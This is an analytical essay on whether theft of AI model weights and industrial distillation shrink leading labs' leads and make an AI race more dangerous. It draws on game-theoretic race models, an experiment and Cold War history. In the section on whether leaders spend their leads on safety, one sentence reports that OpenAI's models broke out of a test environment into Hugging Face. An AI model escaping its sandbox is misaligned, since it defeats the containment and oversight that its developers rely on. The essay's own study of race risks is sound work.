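Tacit skill is even harder to steal. Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line the Gillis quote in War on the Rocks. A newcomer that stole an AI company's methods would probably fail because it lacked this skill. The leading Chinese companies would have less trouble, since they already employ excellent researchers, as even Anthropic says.

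A theft helps more if the stolen model can do AI research, because some of the skill that a thief could not otherwise copy then comes with the weights. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times faster. Without a theft, the developer makes five months of progress every month while its rival makes one, so the gap grows by four months each month. If the rival steals the model and can run it on the same scale, the gap stops growing. The theft therefore helps more the longer the rival would otherwise have gone without such a model, but the rival again needs enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas.

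### Catching up without breaking in

A rival can also narrow the gap without stealing weights, so theft helps it less. If distillation already brings a follower to within four months of the best model on sale, stealing that model gains the follower at most four months.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies said distillation was the core of these companies' strategy, and that it greatly shortened development and reduced its cost. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because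 it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which is puzzling because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both models first appeared. Perhaps the agencies were including later versions of R1 and V3.

Distillation saves money because a developer can reuse a good answer many times. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. Reuters described this case in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, carried by The Straits Times, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The university's researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent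 on other people's breakthroughs. Something similar seems to have happened to East German research.

When American officials complained in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting if it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. At least one American company has also distilled a rival's model. Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at xAI, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

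People disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both claims could be right, since one factor among several can still be the largest. Measuring the effect of distillation would require training a similar Chinese model without distilled data, which no company has much reason to do.

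Anthropic said in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but not level with them. That limit is plausible for developers who mostly copy a better model's answers, because they have to wait until that model is available. As a victim and a competitor, Anthropic might be expected to exaggerate the threat, so its belief that distillation has a limit is worth taking seriously.

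A rival can also download an open-weight model instead of stealing a closed one. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, put the gap at 4.4 months in September. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

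In the most recent estimate, from December 2026, the engineer Sebastian Raschka found that open-weight models had usually been two to six months behind closed models when they were released, as reported in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. The current open-weight leader, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model released only 64 days earlier.

The true gap is probably larger than these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately. Raschka also compared open models only with publicly available closed models, and leading companies may have better ones that they have not released.

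Distillation and downloads therefore make a model that is already on sale less valuable to steal, but they don't help someone who wants an unreleased one. Stealing a model may still be useful even when it is on sale. Glitz and Meyersson expected East German spying to help most in sectors that imported little, where legal access to foreign technology was worst, but they found no sign that it did.

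### A nine-month lead

An example shows how much the chips matter. Suppose a company finishes a model that its rival would need nine months to match, and the rival steals the weights the same day. Before the theft, both were progressing at the same pace. Assume the rival learns nothing from the stolen weights about how to build the next model.

If the stolen model is no use for AI research, the theft removes the company's lead only for a moment. The company keeps improving its models while the rival is stuck with the stolen one, so after three months the company is three months ahead. After nine months, the rival's own work has reached the level of the stolen model, the lead is back to nine months, and the theft no longer makes any difference.

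Now suppose that the model can double the pace of research for anyone who runs as many copies as the company does. A rival with a fraction c of the company's chips can run only that fraction of the copies, so assume that the model adds a fraction c of the full benefit. Each month, the company then makes two months of progress at the old pace, and the rival makes 1 + c. Nine months after the theft, the lead is

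9 + 9 × (2 − (1 + c)) = 18 − 9c

| | Lead on the day of the theft | Nine months later, if the model can't do research | Nine months later, if it can double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Theft, rival has one-eleventh of the chips | 0 | 9 months | 17 months |
| Theft, rival has as many chips | 0 | 9 months | 9 months |

(All the leads are in months of progress at the old pace.)

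Nine months after the theft, a rival with one-eleventh of the company's chips has gained almost nothing from it. A rival with equal chips has halved the lead the company would otherwise have had. A fivefold boost like Banerjee's makes the difference much larger. The lead would be 45 months without a theft, about 42 after a theft by the rival with few chips, and still nine after a theft by the rival with equal chips.

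The example probably understates what a rival with few chips could do. The first copies of a model may be more useful than later ones, because the rival can give them the most important work. If the benefit grew with the square root of the number of chips, for instance, the lead in the middle row would be about 15 months instead of 17. The rival could also distil the stolen model as much as it liked, without paying for access or risking a ban.

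The table also assumes a single theft, but lasting access to the company's systems would shorten a lead far more than one major theft. A spy who took a new model every three months would keep the lead in usable models to at most three months at the old pace, or six at the doubled one. The rival would still need enough chips to run each model on a useful scale, but it would not have to learn how to build any of them.

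## Does a smaller lead make catastrophe more likely?

A smaller lead probably makes catastrophe more likely, but only if the leader would have used a larger lead to improve safety, and there is little evidence that leaders do this. There is also a serious argument that a rival that remains behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up.

For an impartial observer, the main question is whether a smaller lead makes projects less careful. Most work on this question uses mathematical models of races, which give conflicting results.

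### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by skipping precautions. The winner's AI causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

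A team values its own safe success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can then reason as follows:

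1. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds safely with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
2. To overtake, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ. It then wins, and can expect just under s − Δ.
3. Overtaking therefore pays only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to es > Δ.

The leader can stay in front as long as es is no more than Δ. It wants to be as careful as it can without losing, so it chooses

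s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1

and the risk of catastrophe is 1 − s. *Racing to the precipice* gives the same formula, with only a brief justification.

Δ/e is only the upper limit on the leader's caution. The follower loses anyway, so it is no worse off if it drops its own precautions, and the further it drops them, the less careful the leader can be. The model therefore has other stable outcomes, with s as low as Δ. A smaller lead makes these outcomes more dangerous too.

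### What a theft does to the risk

With e = 0.8 and Δ = 0.6, the leader chooses s = 0.75, and the risk of catastrophe is 25%. A theft that halves the lead to 0.3 cuts s to 0.375 and raises the risk to 62.5%. If enmity then rises to 1, the risk reaches 70%. The table repeats the calculation for other leads, always starting from e = 0.8.

| Lead before the theft | Risk before | Risk after theft halves the lead | Risk if enmity also rises to 1 |
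|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 87.5% | 90% |

Theft does the most harm to a leader whose lead is just big enough to let it take every precaution. A leader with twice that lead could lose half of it and still take them all. A leader that is barely ahead has already given up most of its precautions, so theft can't make it drop many more.

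To apply the model to real projects, we need to know how much time a project can save by skipping safety precautions, because the model measures a lead by how much safety the follower would have to sacrifice to catch up. If dropping every precaution would save ten months, a six-month lead counts as 0.6. If it would save only three months, the same lead counts as 2, and a theft that halved it to 1 would leave the risk at zero.

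The model represents the same idea by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. A large µ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With two teams and e = 0.8, the average risk is 59% if µ is 1 and 19% if µ is 4.

Some precautions may not slow development. A commenter on the LessWrong forum page *ai arms race* suggests that developers will have to make their systems safe in some respects if they are to work well in the real world. For example, few customers would pay for an AI system that ignored their instructions. A theft would not tempt developers to drop these precautions, so the model applies only to safety work that doesn't also improve the product.

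The percentages themselves deserve little trust. In the model, the slightest advantage decides the race, so two exactly level teams keep dropping precautions to get ahead of each other until neither has any left. Catastrophe is then certain, even when enmity is only 0.01. In a real race, luck also matters, so dropping a precaution would only slightly improve a team's chance of winning, and teams would presumably stop sooner.

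The risk in the table's last column also depends on the follower becoming more hostile, since only the follower's enmity affects the result in the derivation. A discovered theft mainly angers the victim, usually the leader, and an angrier leader behaves no differently in the model because it was already doing whatever it took to win. For the risk to reach 70%, the thief would have to become more hostile as well, perhaps because the victim retaliated.

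### Why the winner's identity doesn't matter

In the formula, the risk depends on the size of the lead and the follower's enmity, but not on which team is ahead. The theft halves the lead but doesn't change who wins. It does harm only by making the winner less careful, so an impartial observer has as much reason to object to it as the victim's friends do.

The observer would disagree with those friends about some other thefts, though. If a follower stole enough to turn a deficit of 0.6 into a lead of 0.6, the risk would stay at 25%. If the leader stole from the follower and extended its lead from 0.6 to 0.8, the risk would fall to zero, provided that enmity didn't rise. The worst theft would leave the two teams exactly level.

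Real races have more than two competitors. In the model, the leader's safety in such a race depends only on the gap between the top two teams. If two American companies are almost level, a Chinese company that steals from one of them but remains third does not change the modelled risk.

That conclusion assumes every team is equally hostile. If enmity varies, the leader has to keep s at or below the lowest Δ/e among its rivals. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic competitor whose enmity is only 0.2, and 0.6 ahead of a foreign one whose enmity is 0.8. The domestic competitor limits s to 0.5, so the risk is 50%. If the foreign competitor then closes half its gap by theft, it limits s to 0.375, and the risk rises to 62.5%. The theft adds 12.5 percentage points, but would have added 37.5 if the foreign competitor had been the only rival. So a two-team example may greatly exaggerate the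 harm of foreign theft when domestic competition is close.

### When catching up makes a race safer

In *Racing to the precipice*, the follower never wins, and the danger comes from the leader's efforts to stay ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a different result by allowing a follower to deploy its technology while still behind.

In that model, two states learn about a risky technology, passing through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy the technology safely. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, losing gives −e, and winning gives 0.

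A simplified version of the choice facing a state that is behind shows why it might gamble. Suppose that the leader will win safely unless the laggard gets there first, so waiting costs the laggard e. Let w be the chance that the laggard's own attempt settles the race, one way or the other, and let d be the chance that it causes a disaster (which counts as part of w). On average the attempt costs d + (1 − w)e. That is less than e if

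e × w > d

With e = 0.8, w = 50% and d = 10%, the left side is 0.4, so the laggard gambles. If it is so far behind that w is only 12%, the left side is 0.096, and it gives up. It also holds back if enmity is very low. But if the first laggard catches up, it can build an equally powerful system that it understands better, with perhaps a 2% chance of disaster. Closing the gap can therefore make the race safer, because the laggard no longer needs a reckless gamble to have a decent chance of winning.

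In the full model, too, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's less advanced technology settles the race:

- If the product is above a certain threshold, a race with a gap is more dangerous than a tie.
- If it is below the threshold but more than twice the risk of a cautious deployment, a tie is more dangerous.
- If it is lower still, neither is dangerous, because both states wait until they can deploy safely.

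The proof covers races in which cautious deployment is nearly safe, deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge is moderately risky, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. Numerical calculations suggest that bitter rivals are often safer when level under other conditions too. Similar results hold with more than two states, or if no level of knowledge is perfectly safe. (All of these comparisons use the least risky equilibrium, so they describe what happens if rivals manage to settle on the safest behaviour that competition allows.)

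The effect of a theft therefore depends on the thief's position. A laggard with no hope of winning becomes more reckless if it steals enough to have a chance, but a capable and bitterly hostile laggard may become more careful if it draws level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also considers a future in which great powers can't keep any secrets from each other, and expects both effects. It adds that a state with a temporary advantage might take more risks to use it before it disappears.

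The leading Chinese companies are only months behind and employ excellent researchers, so they look more like capable laggards than hopeless ones. The model implies that helping them catch up could reduce the risk if their government is hostile enough, which is an awkward conclusion but not one to dismiss for that reason.

However, a laggard in the model catches up by learning, and the same knowledge makes its technology both more powerful and safer. Someone who steals an AI system's weights gets the power without most of the understanding. The thief could then deploy a system beyond their own level of knowledge, which can't happen in the model and would presumably be more dangerous than anything that can. The stolen system would still have its developer's safety training unless the thief removed it. Stealing training and safety methods is closer to how laggards catch up in the model, so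 the reassuring result applies better to stolen methods than to stolen weights.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* warns outsiders against treating its results as a general case for widening or narrowing gaps. Reducing enmity may work better, since in the model more enmity never lowers the risk. The 2021 argument against espionage relied on this point. According to that argument, closing a gap could sometimes help, but the extra enmity from spying would outweigh the benefit. No calculation supported this judgement, and an undetected theft might not increase enmity at all.

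More recent models also give mixed results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Unlike *Racing to the precipice*, it allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing. When the states are nearly level, both tend to race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. If both states fear catastrophe enough, they pause whatever the gap, so a theft that narrows it makes no difference.

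The leader may also be able to use its lead to bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In their model, if winning is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only when the gap between them is within a certain range. Theft could move the gap into or out of that range. The laggard might also be less interested in a pact if it had already stolen what the leader was offering to share.

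### People who fell behind in an experiment

These models assume that people calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them, who played in pairs as rival technology companies.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of that was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had played Unsafe in every round, and it fell in proportion for those who had played it less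 often.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The table gives the main estimates from that analysis as odds.

| Circumstance | Odds of choosing Unsafe | p-value |
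|---|---|---|
| Opponent chose Unsafe in the previous round | 1.8 times as high | 0.002 |
| Player is one step further ahead | 0.74 times as high | 0.048 |
| The same, without adjusting for the player's first choice | 0.79 times as high | 0.113 |

(A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were really none, and researchers usually want one below 0.05. The first row applies to players who had themselves just chosen Safe, and the other two to rounds after both players had.)

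The effect of falling behind is therefore only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in the other. It also reversed after a player's own Unsafe move: being further ahead then went with more risk-taking. In a simpler analysis that ignored combinations of lead and previous move, players who were ahead took slightly more risks on average, though that difference could easily be chance. The paper's title overstates what its data show. The evidence that players copied a reckless opponent is much stronger.

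The rules also encouraged players who were sure to lose to play Unsafe, because only a player who won or tied could suffer the penalty. In an existential catastrophe, the losers would suffer too.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that a smaller gap makes a race more dangerous overall. Suppose tied players choose Unsafe half the time. The estimate then implies that the leader would choose it 36% of the time and the follower 64% with a gap of two steps, compared with 43% and 57% with a gap of one step. The average is 50% in both cases, because narrowing the gap makes the leader less careful and the follower more careful by the same amount. Closing the gap would be harmful if the leader's choices matter more, which is likely when the leader is about to deploy a dangerous system.

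### Do leaders spend their leads on safety?

A lead gives a project time to be careful, but the project may use that time to get further ahead instead. *Racing to the precipice* rules this out, because a team in its model gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. Real companies can earn more by extending a lead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take this into account in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while knowledge of how to make it safe grows at a steady rate. The chance of disaster rises as the best AI gets further ahead of that knowledge. The firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end permanently.

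If the danger is low, both firms race at full speed even when one is ahead. If the danger is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium. There is instead an equilibrium in which the leader races to a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. A selfish leader may therefore use its lead for safety, but only if it believes the danger is serious.

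A theft can end that pause early by letting the rival catch up. In this model, such a theft is most dangerous when AI is already far ahead of safety research, because both firms then race. If AI is only slightly ahead, both firms pause.

The heads of the leading companies now say the danger is serious. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could substantially reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. If Amodei is right, a theft that shortens the lead by several months could increase the risk a lot.

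There are a few signs that companies will give up some speed or revenue. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model earlier in 2026 because it might help hackers, as The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported. Anthropic also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. But six weeks is much less than a year or two, and a company can restrict who uses a model while developing the next one at full speed.

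Other evidence is less encouraging. Amodei proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first, giving outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). That step does not require the company to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned the same week and accused both of racing towards AI that could improve itself. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting model training, and that any slowdown had to take account of competition, according to The Business Times.

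Later that month, six large AI and chip companies signed an agreement with the White House on safety controls and audits. It sets no limit on how fast they develop AI, as Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out. In Gan's own model, a single company that slows down achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. (If every company instead published its discoveries at once, they would all slow down, since none could get ahead. But theft is partial and usually benefits only one side.)

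None of this is good evidence of what a company with a large lead would do, because the leading American companies are close behind each other. The United States as a whole has a larger lead, and its government could give up some of it by making all American companies slow down. So far, though, the government has mainly tried to extend the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes an administration that wants to remove regulatory barriers to winning, and a president who promises to keep the country in front.

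The first atomic bomb is a historical example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Colleagues later found flaws in his calculation, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945, as *Safety Not Guaranteed* recounts. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the project, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test, and the Soviet Union was four years from its own. The Americans did not use this lead to settle the remaining doubts. This is only weak evidence of recklessness, since they already had good reason to think the test was safe and were still at war with Japan.

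Discounting the model's estimate of harm can account for such doubts. In the main example, halving the lead added 37.5 percentage points to the risk. If there is a one-in-five chance that the leader would spend its lead as the model assumes, and the theft otherwise changes nothing, the expected increase is 7.5 points.

But a lead may be valuable even if the current leader has no plans to use it, because leaders can change their minds. In 2023 Amodei did not think slowing down made much sense. He changed his mind partly because of an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. A worse incident might persuade a government to order a long pause, which would be easier to justify if its companies were two years ahead than if they were two weeks ahead. A theft before then would remove that option.

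### Can anyone trust these models?

A sceptic might reject all of these models because they leave out too much. A government that believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance could sabotage the rival's data centres, cut off its chip supply or start a war. A company could lobby for rules that hurt its competitors. Governments without their own AI projects might also intervene. The sceptic argues that if adding a single missing move can reverse a model's conclusion, the model gives no reason to think that preventing espionage should be a priority.

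One reply is that this objection would rule out any forecast, since no forecast includes everything that might happen. The sceptic can answer that the objection applies only to game theory, which is unusually fragile because each player's best choice depends on everything the others could do. This answer is somewhat persuasive, because *Racing to the precipice* and *Safety Not Guaranteed* disagree about the effect of closing a gap mainly because one of them lets the follower deploy from behind.

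Some of the missing moves could also make catastrophe more likely, and others less likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could make states quick to attack in a crisis, and mention analysts who think espionage would make any such advantage short-lived. If those analysts are right, theft might make war less likely by reassuring the side that is behind. But the victim of a theft might respond with sabotage, and the conflict could escalate.

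So the models are more useful for identifying what to look for than for predicting how much the risk will change. Someone who still has to decide can weight each possibility by how likely it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that a major theft adds five percentage points to the risk by making the leader less careful, a 20% chance that it removes five by calming a frustrated rival, and a 30% chance that it does neither. The expected effect is 0.5 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, or an increase of 1.5 points, far below the 37.5 points in the main example. It would reach zero only if theft seemed as likely to calm the rival as to make the leader less careful, or if the calming effect seemed likely to be much larger.

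## What does spying do to trust and to what rivals know about each other?

Spying that comes to light probably makes rivals trust each other less, although the best-known historical example is weaker evidence for this than it seems. What spies learn can raise or lower the risk. Knowing a rival's progress often makes a race safer, and rivals may need that knowledge before they can agree to slow down. But the same knowledge is dangerous when the slightest lead is enough to win.

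### The exposure of Alan Nunn May

The 2021 argument against espionage gives an example of how spying can damage trust. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist on the wartime atomic project in Canada, passed the Soviet Union data on the Chalk River reactor and a speck of uranium-235. His exposure in 1946 may have made governments less willing to put atomic energy under international control.

The dates seem to fit. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, and British police arrested Nunn May in March. In June the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union had declined to support the plan by the end of the year, and it never took effect.

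But the leaders involved had known about the spying for months. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with documents that exposed the ring, and Canada's prime minister had told President Truman about it by the end of the month. In November, Canada, Britain and the United States still called for a UN commission on international control, and in December the Soviet Union agreed to it.

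The plan also had problems unrelated to Nunn May. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet government was already building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. Any of these disagreements could have defeated the plan, so Nunn May's exposure was probably a minor cause of its failure. Spying that was still undiscovered may have mattered more, because a government that already had the American design had less to gain from giving up its own programme.

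The exposure had a clearer effect on American law. It strengthened the members of Congress who wanted strict secrecy, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 ended most sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. A few months later, Britain decided to build its own bomb. The scandal therefore hurt relations between allies as well as rivals.

### Accusations in 2026

There is less evidence about AI. Chinese officials were still willing to discuss distillation in July 2026. The US agencies' public accusations that September may have made later talks harder, but no public evidence shows that they did.

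The discovery of the recorder in OpenAI's conference room prompted a call to win the AI race, but American leaders had long been promising to stay ahead.

Distrust is different from enmity, and a discovered theft probably affects distrust more. A government may fear a rival's success no more than it did before, yet stop believing that the rival would keep a promise to slow down. How far that belief should fall depends on how much more likely an untrustworthy rival is to spy:

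new odds that the rival is trustworthy = old odds × (chance that a trustworthy rival would spy) / (chance that an untrustworthy one would)

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival would keep an agreement. If 90% of trustworthy governments would spy in the rival's position, and all untrustworthy ones would, catching a spy should lower that estimate only to 47%. But if the spying broke an agreement that both sides had signed, and only 20% of trustworthy governments would do that, compared with 80% of untrustworthy ones, the estimate should fall from 50% to 20%.

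Great powers already assume that others spy on them, so a routine case should change little. But an angry legislature may not reason this way, as Congress showed in 1946.

### When it is dangerous to know

*Racing to the precipice* compares races in which teams know different amounts about capability. It finds that when rivals are hostile enough, a race can become more dangerous as they learn more about each other.

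If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, as before. If each team knows only its own capability x, it has to guess at the rival's, and it chooses

s = x/(1 + e), or s = 1 if that is more than 1

A strong team then takes many precautions because it is probably ahead. It does so even if its rival is just behind, because it doesn't know how close the rival is.

The table shows the average risk with two teams and e = 0.8. As before, a higher µ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

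| µ | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 4 | 0% | 7% | 19% |

When µ is 2 or 4, full knowledge is more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains why. With full knowledge, the danger comes from close races between the two teams, and doubling µ roughly halves the chance of one. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from winners with low capability. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so doubling µ cuts the chance of such a win to about a quarter of what it was.

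### When it is safer to know

In that model, the slightest advantage wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If a team's performance, its capability minus its safety, is better than its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A team that is ahead by 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50. The original model corresponds to an infinite m.

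In the main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, full knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above 6. Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding, and this most affects teams that know they are nearly level, since they were cutting the most corners. Teams that know they are far apart also have little reason to take risks. But a weak team that doesn't know its rival's strength may still hope the rival is weak too, so it keeps taking risks.

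When m is 6, small differences in performance strongly affect who wins. Giving up a tenth of all possible precautions improves a team's performance by 0.1, which would raise an evenly matched team's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. It is hard to believe that an AI company today could gain that much by skipping a tenth of its safety work. If the example is roughly right, knowledge of rivals probably makes the current race safer.

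That could change as the race nears its end. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) expect a race to be more decisive if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less decisive if researchers don't know which methods will work. A model that greatly sped up AI research could also turn a lead of a few weeks into a lasting one. Spying on a rival's progress might then do harm, even if it had been useful a few years earlier.

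The models also assume that both sides have the same information and know that they do. After successful spying, one side knows where both stand and the other doesn't realise it. A follower that secretly learns it is hopelessly behind may stop taking risks, but a leader that doesn't know about the spy can't be reassured by what the spy found.

### Missiles, satellites and a German bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the Americans would think they were losing the race and give up. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and in 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four.

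Photographs from spy satellites did much to correct the mistake. This was observing espionage, and what it revealed was reassuring. Ignorance may have started the American missile build-up, but most of it came after the United States knew the truth, as the country went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

The first atomic bomb is a similar case. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. In November 1944, Allied investigators found evidence that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Information that arrives after a government has committed to a project may be much less useful than it would have been two years earlier.

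Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of secrecy preventing a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without prompting its neighbours to build any, because they didn't know how far behind they were. But few of those neighbours could have joined a nuclear race anyway. These cases show that the mechanisms are possible, but they are too few and too different from one another to show which mechanism is usually stronger.

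### Why pacing needs a view inside

Knowledge about rivals is also useful when competitors might agree to slow their race. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which models a leader that may pause for safety research, also shows when two equally advanced firms would slow down together. In the model, full speed is 1, and the safety threshold, which is the level of AI known to be safe, rises at a fixed speed g. Disaster is possible only above that threshold.

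Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Let h be the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while the firms race ahead of the threshold. (If the hazard rises as they get further ahead, h is the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.) Two level firms starting at the threshold can then reach these outcomes:

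| Hazard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| h between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is worth the risk to them. The upper limit is higher because it applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. If that firm slows down, it falls behind its rival, so it will hold back only if the hazard is greater.

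Between the limits, each firm paces if it expects the other to pace and races if it expects the other to race. A loss of trust could do the most damage in this range. A discovered theft could make both firms race just by convincing each that the other was going to, even if it didn't change their profits or their views of the danger.

Pacing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a rival sees new capabilities only after a fixed lag, L. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap, so a longer lag makes cheating more tempting.

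An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a year at full speed raises a firm's profits by 82% and cuts its rival's by 26% (α = 0.6 and β = 0.3). Safety advances at half of full speed, and firms value profits a year away at about two-thirds of today's. The model then gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard per year while racing above the threshold | Longest lag |
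|---|---|
| 0.10 | None, since the firms race anyway |
| 0.16 | 3 months |
| 0.18 | 10 months |
| 0.20 | 18 months |
| 0.25 | Nearly 4 years |
| 0.30 or more | Any lag |

(A hazard of 0.20 means about an 18% chance of disaster in a year.)

Better information matters most when the danger is just high enough for firms to consider slowing down. A spy who reported on a rival's unreleased models would shorten the lag. But spying deters cheating only if the rival knows that somebody is watching, so a spy whom nobody suspects does no damage to trust but has no deterrent effect. Better information can make pacing possible, but even with no lag, firms may still race unless the hazard is above the upper limit.

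### Half-transparency

More transparency doesn't always help when trust is low. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop but cannot restart. When one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay, and each firm fears that the other may be the kind that never stops.

The firms can end the race by both stopping on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other sees this and follows. Faster news about each other makes stopping first more attractive, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it also makes an agreed date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to carry on briefly to check that the other has really stopped, and if both do this, neither stops.

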